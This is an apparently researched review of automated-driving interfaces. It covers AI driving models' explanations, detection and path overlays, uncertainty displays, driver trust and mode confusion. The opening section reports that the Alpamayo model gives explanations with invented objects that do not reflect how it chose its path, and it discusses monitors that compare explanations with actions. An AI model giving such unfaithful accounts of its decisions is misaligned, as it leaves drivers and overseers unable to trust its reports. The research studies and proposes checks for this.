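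In Yu and colleagues' more realistic scenes, 43 of the 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 contained claims that the images did not support. Some put a real vehicle in the wrong place, for example by describing a car in the next lane as "directly ahead". Explanations were usually sound for following another car (40 of 52) but much less often for changing lanes (16 of 42), when a driver might most want to know the reason.

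Objects invented in a model's explanations can also affect its driving. On one quiet suburban route in the CARLA simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck while its explanations mentioned nonexistent speed bumps and animals, and it did not finish any of the four trials. When the researchers replaced its explanations with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

### How developers have responded

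Nvidia favors having its driving model reason in words partly because this improves driving. The company reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. But reasoning can improve driving without accurately explaining it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. Nvidia's Marco Pavone, who also worked on Alpamayo-R1, is a co-author.

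On 200 examples, Alpamayo's paths often improved after reinforcement learning even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The proposed solution is a second model, Pinocchio, trained to check whether the description fits the image, whether the reason follows from the description, and whether the decision and path follow from the reason. The driving model earns rewards for passing these checks.

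By their measure, this made explanations 4 percent more faithful than Nvidia-style training for agreement between words and actions, and 18 percent more faithful than training on path accuracy alone. The model was also 1.6 times as responsive as an existing leading model to edits in images of rare situations. For example, if a model's explanation for changing lanes is that a fallen tree blocks the way, it should go straight when the tree is edited out. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can pass every consistency check and still have played no part in choosing the path.

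Another approach is to check, while the car is driving, whether its planned path matches its explanation. Among Yu and colleagues' 100 cases with sound explanations, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match the explanation were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. Their best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Unsafe plans should be much rarer in normal driving, so with the same false-alarm rate, nearly all the alarms would be false. People had also removed the unsound explanations beforehand, which a car would have to do by itself.

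Nguyen and colleagues see a deeper trade-off. If a car's explanations control its path, an invented object can stop the car or a false "all clear" can cause a crash. If they have little control, the car is safer from such errors, but the explanations tell the driver little about what the car will do. The researchers suggest catching false explanations before they affect the steering, or limiting how much explanations can influence safety-critical decisions. These Alpamayo results all come from models that preceded Alpamayo 2 Super, which Nvidia released in August 2026.

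## Showing what the car detects, plans and doubts

If markings on the windshield showed which road users the car had detected and where it planned to go, the driver could compare both with what they see on the road. Suppose every pedestrian on a busy street has a box around them except one, who is about to step off the curb. The missing box suggests the software hasn't detected that person. If the line showing the car's planned path also runs through the spot where the pedestrian will be, the car probably won't stop.

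A driver who compares the overlay with the road can see that the car has missed a hazard even when the car issues no takeover request, as in a silent failure. The comparison is reliable only if the overlay shows the information the driving software is using, and in an end-to-end system it may not.

### Comparing the overlay with the road

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane ahead of a car traveling at 50 km/h.

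| Box around the pedestrian | Planned path | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Ends before the pedestrian | The car has detected the pedestrian and plans to stop |
| Yes | Runs through the pedestrian | The car has detected the pedestrian, but its plan does not allow for them |
| No | Runs through the pedestrian | The car has missed the pedestrian |
| No | Ends before the pedestrian | The car is stopping for something else, or the box is late |

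Boxes around detected objects would not show the driver that the car will keep driving toward a hazard it has detected, as Ford's cruise control can do with stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A line showing the car's planned path would, but only once it reaches the hazard. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared can stop in time only if the pedestrian is at least 2.5 seconds away. A line showing the next three seconds of driving gives that driver half a second to notice the problem. At 70 mph the same driver needs 3.7 seconds, so a three-second line would reach a stopped car too late for the driver to brake in time.

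A missing box is good evidence that the software has missed a pedestrian only if the overlay rarely drops boxes for pedestrians it has detected. Suppose the software misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and the overlay briefly drops the box for 2 percent of those detected. Of 10,000 pedestrians, 100 would have no box because the software missed them, and 198 would temporarily have no box because the overlay dropped it. A missing box would then indicate a real miss only about a third of the time.

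The driver also has to be looking at the pedestrian already, because a missing box cannot attract attention. For a driver who has seen the pedestrian, the overlay mainly saves the time they might otherwise spend waiting to see whether the car will brake.

In *Walking the Line*, the abstract of a simulator experiment, Kyung Hun Jung's research group argued that a projected path might let drivers notice a coming crash even if the car never asked for help. A later experiment by Jung and colleagues found that it did improve drivers' responses to silent failures, according to Wang, He and colleagues (2026) in *From Awareness to Intent*. Wang, He and colleagues then compared paths with boxes.

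### Six silent failures

Wang and colleagues tested 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a simulated Level 2 car. All of them owned a car with driving automation or knew its features. The researchers divided them into four groups of 12:

- **No overlay.**
- **Detections:** labeled boxes around the objects the car had detected, blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights.
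- **Planned path:** a green line showing the next three to five seconds of driving, with shading for the distance the car needed to stop.
- **Both:** the boxes and the path together.

Half of each group drove by day and half at night. Every driver met six silent failures on a loop through a simulated town. In three of them, the hazard was in plain view, such as a construction zone or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, and the driver had to anticipate it from a clue, such as a parked car that someone might step out from behind. The hazard or clue came into view 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

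During each failure, the overlay left out the box around the hazard, drew the path through the hazard, or did both, depending on the group. No alert sounded. The simulation paused after each event, and drivers rated their awareness, their trust and how safe they felt.

| Compared with no overlay | Self-rated awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
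| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and went up to 7. Trust ratings averaged 46 and ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers who saw only boxes rated their awareness 0.45 points higher than those who saw boxes and a path. The researchers suggest that the combined overlay was too cluttered.

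Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 reported events; the study design had 288. The type of overlay had no significant main effect on whether they took over, but the odds were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones.

The researchers calculated that, with 12 drivers per group, the experiment had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the overlays, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit. The test for success was also lenient. A driver passed by turning the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way before the collision, and the simulation then skipped ahead as if the driver had avoided it. Takeovers came 1.1 seconds before the collision on average. At 50 km/h, even hard braking has to begin about one second before a collision to prevent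 it, so some of the "successful" drivers might have crashed.

### The indirect effect through awareness

Although the overlays had no significant overall effect on takeovers, Wang and colleagues found evidence of an indirect one. Their analysis, called a path analysis, splits the influence of an overlay into two routes. The indirect route goes through awareness: the overlay raises awareness, and drivers with higher awareness take over more often. The direct route covers everything else. The strength of the indirect route is the product of its two steps:

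indirect effect = effect of overlay on awareness × link between awareness and takeover

For the boxes, this is 0.840 × 0.512, or about 0.43. The result is on a scale of underlying tendency to take over, so it does not mean 43 percentage points.

| Compared with no overlay | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.01 |
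| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues conclude that the overlays helped mainly by improving awareness. For the planned path, however, the direct effect was about as large as the indirect one and in the opposite direction, so the total effect was close to zero. The estimate of the direct effect is too imprecise to show that displaying the path did harm.

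A more serious problem for this conclusion is that drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew whether they had caught it. A driver who had just braked for a pedestrian had better reason to report high awareness than one who had just hit a pedestrian. Catching the failure could therefore have raised the ratings, rather than greater awareness helping drivers catch it. The researchers randomly assigned the overlays but could not randomly assign awareness, so the analysis cannot show which caused the other.

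The study measured awareness with SART, the self-rating questionnaire, which can reflect confidence as much as knowledge. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues recorded brain activity. Drivers who rated their awareness higher had a weaker alpha rhythm over the parietal area, which is a common sign of visual attention. But the statistical model that included this link explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the rhythm. Wang and colleagues report lower awareness ratings at night in their results but describe them as higher in their discussion.

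The results mainly show what prepared drivers can do with these overlays. Every driver had practiced with the assigned overlay and had experienced one silent failure before the test began, so they knew what a missing box or a bad path could mean and that the car might fail again without warning. An owner who has driven for months without a failure might not look for a mismatch between the overlay and the road, or might not understand it.

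### Trust in a car that is failing

Showing drivers the car's planned path raised their trust in the car, even though it was repeatedly about to hit something. Whether that increase is good depends on what drivers trusted the car to do.

Many researchers use John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability in the current situation. Too much trust leads drivers to stop checking, and too little leads them to switch off a system that could help them.

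Suppose a driver's trust is 60 out of 100 both when the car is driving well and when it is about to crash. A display that raises trust to 80 in both situations does not improve calibration. A display that raises trust to 80 when the car is driving well but lowers it to 20 when a crash is near improves calibration greatly, even though average trust falls from 60 to 50.

Wang and colleagues collected trust ratings only after failures, when a well-calibrated driver would have had little trust in the car. An increase of 16 to 21 points could therefore be a harm, or it may show that drivers valued a car that exposed its bad plans in time for them to act. A single rating cannot distinguish reasonable trust in the display to reveal mistakes from unreasonable trust in the car not to make them. To measure calibration, the researchers would also have needed ratings from events that the car handled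 correctly.

Other research gives some reason for concern. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauss and colleagues, 2021), 20 people rode through a virtual city in which a child, a dog and a blind person crossed the road unexpectedly. The car always detected them and stopped. Average trust was 3.80 with no display and 5.41 to 5.69 with any of four displays, which included a warning symbol, a light strip and a circle around the hazard.

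With a display, participants in that experiment were also more willing to leave the car in control during these encounters. On a scale from 1 ("me") to 7 (the car), their preference rose from 3.25 without a display to between 4.65 and 5.15 with one. Their trust was justified because the car never failed. If a Level 2 car handled 99 such crossings and missed the next, the same willingness could delay the driver's response.

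Designers can make overtrust worse if they treat trust as a score to maximize. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm adjusted 16 features of a head-up overlay, such as the size and transparency of its markings, according to users' ratings. The study followed 74 participants over three days, and those whose displays the algorithm kept adjusting gave better ratings for trust, perceived safety and mental workload. The simulated car was Level 4, so its passengers had nothing to supervise. In a supervised car, the same method would favor displays that made drivers feel safe, whether or not they were. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025) warns that poorly chosen explanations can cause overtrust and complacency.

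### Imperfect detections on real streets

People can adjust their trust to a car's mistakes only if the display shows those mistakes. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested this with semantic segmentation, in which software assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". The researchers colored each class differently, expecting viewers to assume the car had missed anything left uncolored.

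Their first experiment used a simulated city with perfect coloring. The 32 participants rated their awareness at 19.56 on SART when the colors were overlaid on road users and traffic signs. The score was 16.94 when the same information appeared on a tablet and 16.25 with no coloring. Participants also trusted the car more with the overlay than with the tablet, but the comparison with no coloring narrowly missed statistical significance.

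For the second experiment, the researchers ran a real segmentation network on video of a drive through Ulm, Germany. The colors flickered when the network changed its classification, and the researchers left the flicker in to convey the network's uncertainty. Awareness ratings among 41 viewers rose from 16.61 without the colors to 21.02 with them. Average trust was nearly the same (3.31 and 3.32).

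Trust may have risen in some viewers and fallen in others, leaving the average unchanged. One viewer said the display revealed how poor the recognition still was, and that without it they had trusted the system too much. The researchers had hoped for this kind of correction. But on average, viewers rated the car's object recognition higher with the coloring than without it, so many may have taken the colors as a sign of competence despite the flicker.

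For *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), 216 people in the United States each watched one of eight versions of a similar drive. The versions showed different combinations of detected objects, predictions of what other road users would do, and the car's own path. None of the three significantly changed overall awareness.

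Viewers trusted the car less when they could see its path (3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.54), the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. Showing predictions increased mental workload from 9.89 to 12.40 on a 20-point scale, and people found the picture more cluttered. Viewers who did not see the predictions rated the car's ability to recognize pedestrians higher (5.65 out of 7, compared with 4.51). The researchers interpret their results as a sign of overtrust. Many people seem to have assumed the software worked well until they saw its output.

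*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two later online studies, with 280 and 238 participants, which found that showing the planned path raised trust. The effect of a path therefore seems to depend on how it looks and what the car is doing. In the 2022 study, the researchers drew the path by hand, so viewers were not judging real planning software.

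These viewers also had less to do than a supervising driver, because they watched videos and could not take over. Their ratings show how they felt about the car but not whether they would have caught its mistakes. Wang and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to silent failures, although its groups were small.

### What a confidence figure means

Boxes and paths show what the software has detected and planned. An uncertainty display also shows how confident the software is. The confidence scores behind this display are calibrated if they match how often the software is right. For example, of all the objects it labels "pedestrian" with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent should be pedestrians. If only 60 percent are, the software is overconfident.

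A figure can be right on average and still mislead the driver. Suppose a car detects 990 of the 1,000 pedestrians it passes in clear weather and 55 of the 100 it passes in fog. It detects 95% of pedestrians overall, but only 55% in fog.

| | Pedestrians | Detected | Actual rate | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1,000 | 990 | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Fog | 100 | 55 | 55% | 95% | 55% |
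| All conditions | 1,100 | 1,045 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Both displays are calibrated over the whole trip, but only display B would help a driver decide when to watch more closely. To calibrate their trust, drivers need a display that shows when reliability changes.

A confidence score is given only to objects the car detects, so it does not cover pedestrians the car misses. The detection rates in the example also count missed pedestrians, but the car has to estimate those rates from conditions such as fog, using earlier tests in which people had labeled every pedestrian.

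Few drivers could make use of a changing percentage at 70 mph, so designers turn it into something simpler:

- **A character:** a face or figure that looks or gestures as if unsure.
- **Bars:** more bars for greater ability to cope.
- **A heartbeat:** a faster pulse for greater uncertainty.
- **A light strip or vibrating seat:** signals that people can notice without looking at a screen.
- **Color on the road:** an overlay whose hue changes with the confidence of each prediction.

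Color seems to convey uncertainty especially well. In Kunze's 2019 doctoral thesis at Loughborough University in England, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, people sorted overlay designs from low to high uncertainty. They ordered changes in hue and animation most consistently and also rated them highly. The 2023 study by Colley and colleagues also found that color conveyed uncertainty best. But if a display switches from green to yellow at a fixed confidence level, choosing that level involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as setting a collision warning.

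### Experiments with uncertainty displays

Two early simulator experiments found opposite effects on trust. Beller and colleagues (2013) showed drivers a face with hand gestures when the automation reached its limits. Drivers who saw it took over with more time to collision and had higher awareness and trust. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars to show the automation's ability to keep driving. According to *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024), drivers who saw the bars trusted the automation less, but Helldin and colleagues argued that the drivers' trust was better calibrated. Drivers with the bars also took over sooner than those without them.

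The two results on trust need not conflict. A good uncertainty display should lower trust when the car is driving poorly and raise it when the car is driving well, so average trust depends on how often the car drives poorly during the test. Drivers took over earlier with the displays in both experiments, which is better evidence than average trust that the displays worked. However, drivers in both experiments had no ordinary distraction, such as a video, so they had little reason to look away from the road or the display.

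Kunze gave participants other tasks. In the first experiment, a heartbeat display behind the steering wheel beat faster as fog built up and the automation became less certain. The display improved trust calibration and situation awareness, which Kunze measured with SAGAT. Because SAGAT tests what people know, this evidence is stronger than a self-rating. But the display also led participants to check more often, which they found tiring, and Gerber and colleagues point out that it interfered with participants' other activities, so drivers might turn off a display like this.

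Kunze then moved the signal to a light strip and a vibrating seat. People made fewer monitoring glances and reported less effort than with the heartbeat display, and the benefits for driving and trust remained. In another experiment, Kunze gave people separate uncertainty information for different driving functions, such as steering and speed control. This could help drivers know what to prepare for, but the results suggested that the extra detail increases workload.

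Gerber and colleagues tested whether an uncertainty display could compete with entertainment. Their 215 participants watched videos on a head-up display in a simulated Level 3 car, in one of four groups:

| Group | What happened as uncertainty rose |
|---|---|
| Video only | The video kept playing |
| Bars | Wing-shaped bars beside the video grew and changed from green through yellow to red |
| Interruption | At high uncertainty, "check environment" replaced the picture while the sound continued |
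| Bars and interruption | The bars changed first, and then the message replaced the picture |

Interrupting the video made people alternate between the video and the road, and the effect was stronger when the bars gave advance notice. As one hazard developed about 13 minutes into the drive, people in the two interruption groups watched the road, while the others mostly watched the video. The group with both bars and interruptions looked up sooner than the group with interruptions alone.

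Bars without interruptions made monitoring worse than no uncertainty display. Perhaps green bars reassured people that they could keep watching the video, or the bars drew their eyes without giving them a reason to look at the road. The study analyzed gaze and usability rather than takeovers, so it does not show how many collisions the interruptions would prevent. A Level 2 driver should not be watching a video anyway. But the result is a reason for carmakers not to rely on drivers to respond to an uncertainty gauge on a screen.

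### When the car is confident and wrong

All these displays depend on the software becoming less confident when it is likely to fail, but in many silent failures its confidence does not fall. Software that has missed a pedestrian may report high confidence that the lane is empty. A green signal could then be worse than no signal because it encourages the driver to relax.

Whether the display helps overall depends on how many failures it flags and how much drivers relax when it is green. Suppose a driver catches 80 percent of failures without the display, 95 percent when it is yellow, but only 40 percent when it is green.

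| Failures that turn the display yellow | Caught on yellow | Caught on green | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| 50 of 100 | 47.5 | 20 | 67.5 |

The first display helps slightly, and the second does considerable harm, although it flags half of all failures. These figures are invented, but they show that researchers have to test what drivers do when the car fails while the signal is green, as well as how they respond to a yellow signal.

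A display based on conditions such as fog, as in degradation detection, can turn yellow before the car makes a mistake, even when the system reports high confidence. But it helps little with an unfamiliar object on a clear day.

Developers could also calibrate the confidence figures separately for different roads, weather and types of object, but they would need enough examples of each to estimate how often the software fails. They might have ten thousand examples of pedestrians in fog but only three of fallen ladders, which is too few for a good estimate.

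A third option is to show uncertainty only when it is high, as Beller and colleagues did, so the driver never sees a green signal. This removes the explicit reassurance, but drivers may come to treat the absence of a signal as reassurance too, as they do when an alarm stays silent.

Boxes and paths are a better answer because they can expose a mistake however confident the software is. Wang and colleagues left confidence figures out of the overlays in their experiment to avoid overloading drivers, but a driver could still see that the pedestrian had no box or that the path ran through the roadworks. Colley and colleagues argued in 2021 that an abstract uncertainty symbol doesn't show the cause of the problem, while colors on the road users show which ones the software is uncertain about.

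This answer works only if the driver is watching the road and checking the overlay against it, and green bars might discourage that checking. No group in Wang and colleagues' experiment saw an uncertainty display together with boxes or a path, so it is unclear whether a reassuring signal would have made drivers slower to notice a missing box.

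## Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a driver believes the automation is in one state but it is in another. For example, a driver may see a stopped car in good time but not brake, because they believe the automation is on and will slow for it, when it is off or in a mode that does not slow for stopped cars. Drivers often discover the error through an automation surprise, when the car does not behave as they expected. Mode confusion can happen even to drivers who never look away from the road.

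### Airline pilots and their flight computers

Psychologists first described mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where the same key does different things in different modes. A word processor changes mode only when its user presses something. The flight management system of an airliner, which can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing, also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed leaves the permitted range.

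Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the aircraft's automation had surprised them. Of the 135 who replied, 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent that the aircraft could not sustain at a suitable speed, and the system switched to another mode to correct the speed. The rate could then change sharply without any action by the crew.

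Another crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000 and they did not update the programmed altitude. The aircraft stayed level at the point where it should have begun to descend, although the autopilot and the descent mode were both on. By the time the pilots worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator. Fourteen had flown computerized cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but unusual situations exposed large gaps:

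| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out a necessary step, disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Give the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
| Leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid another aircraft | 14 suggested at least one method that would not have worked |

The missing step in the aborted takeoff matters because the automatic throttle pushes the levers toward takeoff thrust below 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, they move forward again. Three of the pilots could describe this correctly after the flight but had not applied it during the exercise. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge.

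In another test, the simulator cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The matching symbols vanished from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight at it. People are poor at spotting a problem when the only sign is that something has disappeared.

Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to cause trouble, the pilots were volunteers, and only 15 percent of those who received the survey answered it, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary flights. But the results show that professionals with long experience of a system can use it smoothly every day without knowing what it will do in an emergency.

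### An override that switched off speed control

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed while landing at San Francisco. According to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the accident, the pilot flying selected a mode during the final approach that made the aircraft begin to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle to counteract the climb. The automatic throttle responded by switching to HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed.

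According to *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, the pilot did not understand that this combination of actions would turn off automatic speed control. The second pilot, who was probably dealing with the wing flaps, had not noticed the earlier mode selection. The NTSB listed the unintended loss of speed control among the probable causes, along with poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely.

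### The machine's states and the driver's beliefs

Engineers can represent a system with modes as a state diagram, with a box for each state and arrows for the events that move the system between states. To study mode confusion, they need two diagrams, one of the machine and one of the driver's beliefs about it. Both start in the same state. Mode confusion begins when an event moves them to different states.

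Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, apply this kind of analysis to ordinary cruise control, using an incident in which Degani was driving. He had set the cruise control to 40 mph in slow, rainy traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles, and by then he had forgotten about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast down the ramp and slow before a bend.

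| Event | Machine's state | Driver's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sets 40 mph | Controlling speed | Controlling speed |
| Driver accelerates to 60 mph | Overridden, with 40 mph still set | Overridden |
| Ten miles pass | Overridden, with 40 mph still set | Off |
| Driver releases the accelerator | Waiting for the speed to fall to 40 mph | Off, so the car will keep slowing |
| Speed falls to 40 mph | Controlling speed again | Off, until the car surges |

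Degani lost control as the car sped into the empty intersection at the end of the ramp. Nothing in the car had indicated that the cruise control was still engaged.

Forgetting was only part of the problem. The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was merely switched on, with no speed set, or engaged and overridden. In the first state, a car whose driver lifts off the accelerator keeps slowing. In the second, it holds 40 mph. A designer can check for this fault with a simple test. If d(s) is what the driver can see in state s, and next(s, e) is what the car does after event e, then a display is inadequate when two states exist for which

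d(s₁) = d(s₂), but next(s₁, e) ≠ next(s₂, e)

A driver facing such a display has to remember how the car got into its present state, even if they know the system perfectly.

Automatic transitions make the two diagrams diverge because they need no action from the driver. A driver who presses a button at least knows that something may have changed, but may get no such cue when steering assistance drops out as the lane lines fade.

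A control with several effects causes a different error, in which the driver's deliberate action also has an effect the driver did not intend. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which a pilot selected a lower altitude. This would ordinarily have changed only the target, but because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, it also selected a descent with the engines at idle. The crew did not discover this until ten seconds before impact.

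Weak feedback then lets the error persist. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, found several examples in cars of the time. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes-Benz E-Class, a steering-wheel icon turned from green to grey when the steering assistance was on but not working properly. When the automation dropped out, some cars sounded a warning only if the driver was not holding the wheel. Drivers who were watching the road, as they should have been, were likely to miss a silent change of color.

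On a bend, a driver has little time to notice that the steering assistance has dropped out. Suppose a car 1.9 meters wide is centered in a lane 3.6 meters wide, on a curve with a radius of 1,000 meters. If the assistance drops out at 70 mph and the car goes straight, it reaches the lane line in about 1.3 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would start to correct the steering only after the car had begun to leave the lane.

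*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and difficulty with prediction. These three problems closely match the perceiving, understanding and projecting in Endsley's definition of situation awareness. A brighter icon can help drivers identify the mode, but a driver who recognizes the icon may still not know what the mode does.

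### BlueCruise above 80 mph

Ford's BlueCruise has all three weaknesses, at least in the version on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The car steers and controls speed in both of its modes, but the driver's duties differ:

| | Hands-free | Hands-required |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Certain mapped highways | Any road with suitable lanes and markings |
| What the car monitors | The driver's gaze | The driver's gaze and force on the steering wheel |
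| Highest cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

A driver traveling hands-free at 78 mph might press the accelerator to pass a truck. At 80 mph the car switches to hands-required mode and changes the icon behind the steering wheel, but the driver is watching the truck and notices neither. The driver thinks they have only sped up. Their mental model of the system doesn't include a mode change caused by pressing the accelerator.

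The car keeps steering exactly as before, so the driver cannot detect the change from its movement and still believes they may leave their hands in their lap. According to the NTSB, the first reminder to hold the wheel comes after 15 seconds without detected steering input, and it is only visual. At 80 mph the car covers about 540 meters in that time. A driver who still believes the car is in hands-free mode might also misread the reminder. Alerts in that mode concern where the driver is looking, so the driver might look up at the road, think they had complied, and not take hold of the wheel.

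Letting go of the wheel in a mode that requires hands on it is a fairly mild form of mode confusion, because the car is still steering and the driver is supposed to watch the road in either mode. It becomes dangerous if the steering fails or the lane ends before the driver has a hand on the wheel. A driver who mistakenly held the wheel in hands-free mode would only be less comfortable.

The two icons also cover only part of what the driver needs to know. While BlueCruise is running, automatic emergency braking can be on or off, the cruise control can be the standard version or an "intelligent" one that adjusts to the speed limit, and Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles may or may not apply. Together with the two BlueCruise modes, these make 16 combinations, and each icon covers eight of them. When the car enters a work zone with a reduced speed limit, for instance, it slows down only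 if the intelligent version is on. A driver who has seen the car slow for one work zone could be surprised at the next.

The NTSB found that both drivers in the fatal BlueCruise crashes were probably distracted and relied too heavily on the automation, and that the Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol. It did not attribute either crash to mode confusion. Ford's data from the San Antonio trip include mode changes and hands-off alerts, up to about five and a half minutes before the crash. Researchers could use records like these to count how often drivers keep their hands off the wheel after the car switches to hands-required mode. They would still have to ask the drivers why, because some will have noticed the change and ignored it. The records are also incomplete, because none of the car's data sources stores whether the intelligent cruise control was on.

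### Overrides

An override suspends part of the automation without turning it off. Drivers need this, for example to speed up briefly when merging. But it creates an in-between state, and different controls leave the car in different ones. In the cruise control that Andre and Degani analyzed, the two pedals worked like this:

| Driver's action | Effect on automatic speed control | How it comes back |
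|---|---|---|
| Presses the accelerator | Suspends it | By itself, when the car slows to the set speed |
| Presses the brake | Disengages it but keeps the set speed in memory | When the driver presses "resume" |

Degani had forgotten that his accelerator override could end by itself, and it did. The Asiana pilot did not realize that an override had left speed control off. A driver who switches between cars with different override rules could make either mistake.

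With supervised automation, the driver must also keep track of whether the car is steering. In BlueCruise's hands-free mode, the driver can turn the wheel without ending the automation, as long as the car stays in its lane. A driver who nudges the wheel could therefore wrongly assume that the whole system has switched off. A driver who holds down the accelerator could feel the car steering and wrongly assume that it is also still managing its speed.

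NTSB's preliminary report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (July 15, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on the evening of June 19, which the agency is still investigating. A Tesla Model 3 was on a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit that ended at an intersection where drivers had to turn right. The driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight through the intersection, hit a house at more than 70 mph and killed a woman inside.

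The NTSB has not called this mode confusion, and it had not determined the cause when it published the report. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* overstates the agency's findings by reporting that it had blamed the driver rather than FSD. The recorded data show how far the driver pressed the accelerator, but not why. According to The Next Web, the driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The pedal data could look the same whether he lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator, mistook it for the brake or wanted to go faster, and none of these explanations requires him to have been wrong about which mode the car was in.

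AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) contrasts the driver's statement that the software was on with the finding, from the car's data, that he had overridden it. Both can be true if the system was engaged but overridden, like the cruise control Degani describes. The preliminary report does not specify whether FSD was still steering.

To establish mode confusion in any crash, investigators need evidence of both the automation's state and the driver's belief about it. Better data recorders would supply only evidence of the automation's state. For evidence of the driver's belief, investigators depend on what drivers remember and are willing to admit, or on behavior that makes sense only if the driver was mistaken, such as waiting with both feet off the pedals for a response from a system that was off.

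### Design principles and other remedies

Carsten and Martens propose six goals for the displays and controls of automated cars:

1. Give drivers the understanding they need of what the automation can do and what state it is in, so that they make few mode errors.
2. Help drivers calibrate their trust.
3. Keep drivers' attention, and their readiness to step in, at the right level.
4. Minimize automation surprises.
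5. Keep drivers comfortable, with little uncertainty or stress.
6. Be easy to use.

For the first goal, they argue that a driver should be able to tell with one short glance whether a function is on. They do not think displaying the SAE level would help, because it is too coarse to show whether the car can change lanes or handle a roundabout. At a minimum, they want the car to indicate whether it can steer and control speed in the current conditions, whether it can handle the maneuvers the current road requires, and whether it can follow a route from one road to another.

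The goals can conflict. A chime at every mode change would reduce mode errors, but on a road with patchy lane markings it might sound every minute, and drivers would come to ignore it. Carsten and Martens also thought that Tesla's detailed picture of surrounding traffic was better at building trust than at preparing a driver to intervene, because it took the driver's eyes off the road and did not make clear what the car had failed to detect. They based the goals on earlier design theory and a review of displays on the market, so the list is expert judgment rather than an experimental result.

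Some experiments support more conspicuous signals. In Van den Beukel and colleagues' experiment, drivers noticed a light around the windshield more often than an icon. In Aghaei's, far fewer people missed a takeover request when it came with text and speech. Neither experiment tested mode changes, but a driver who overlooks or misreads a takeover icon will probably do the same with a mode icon.

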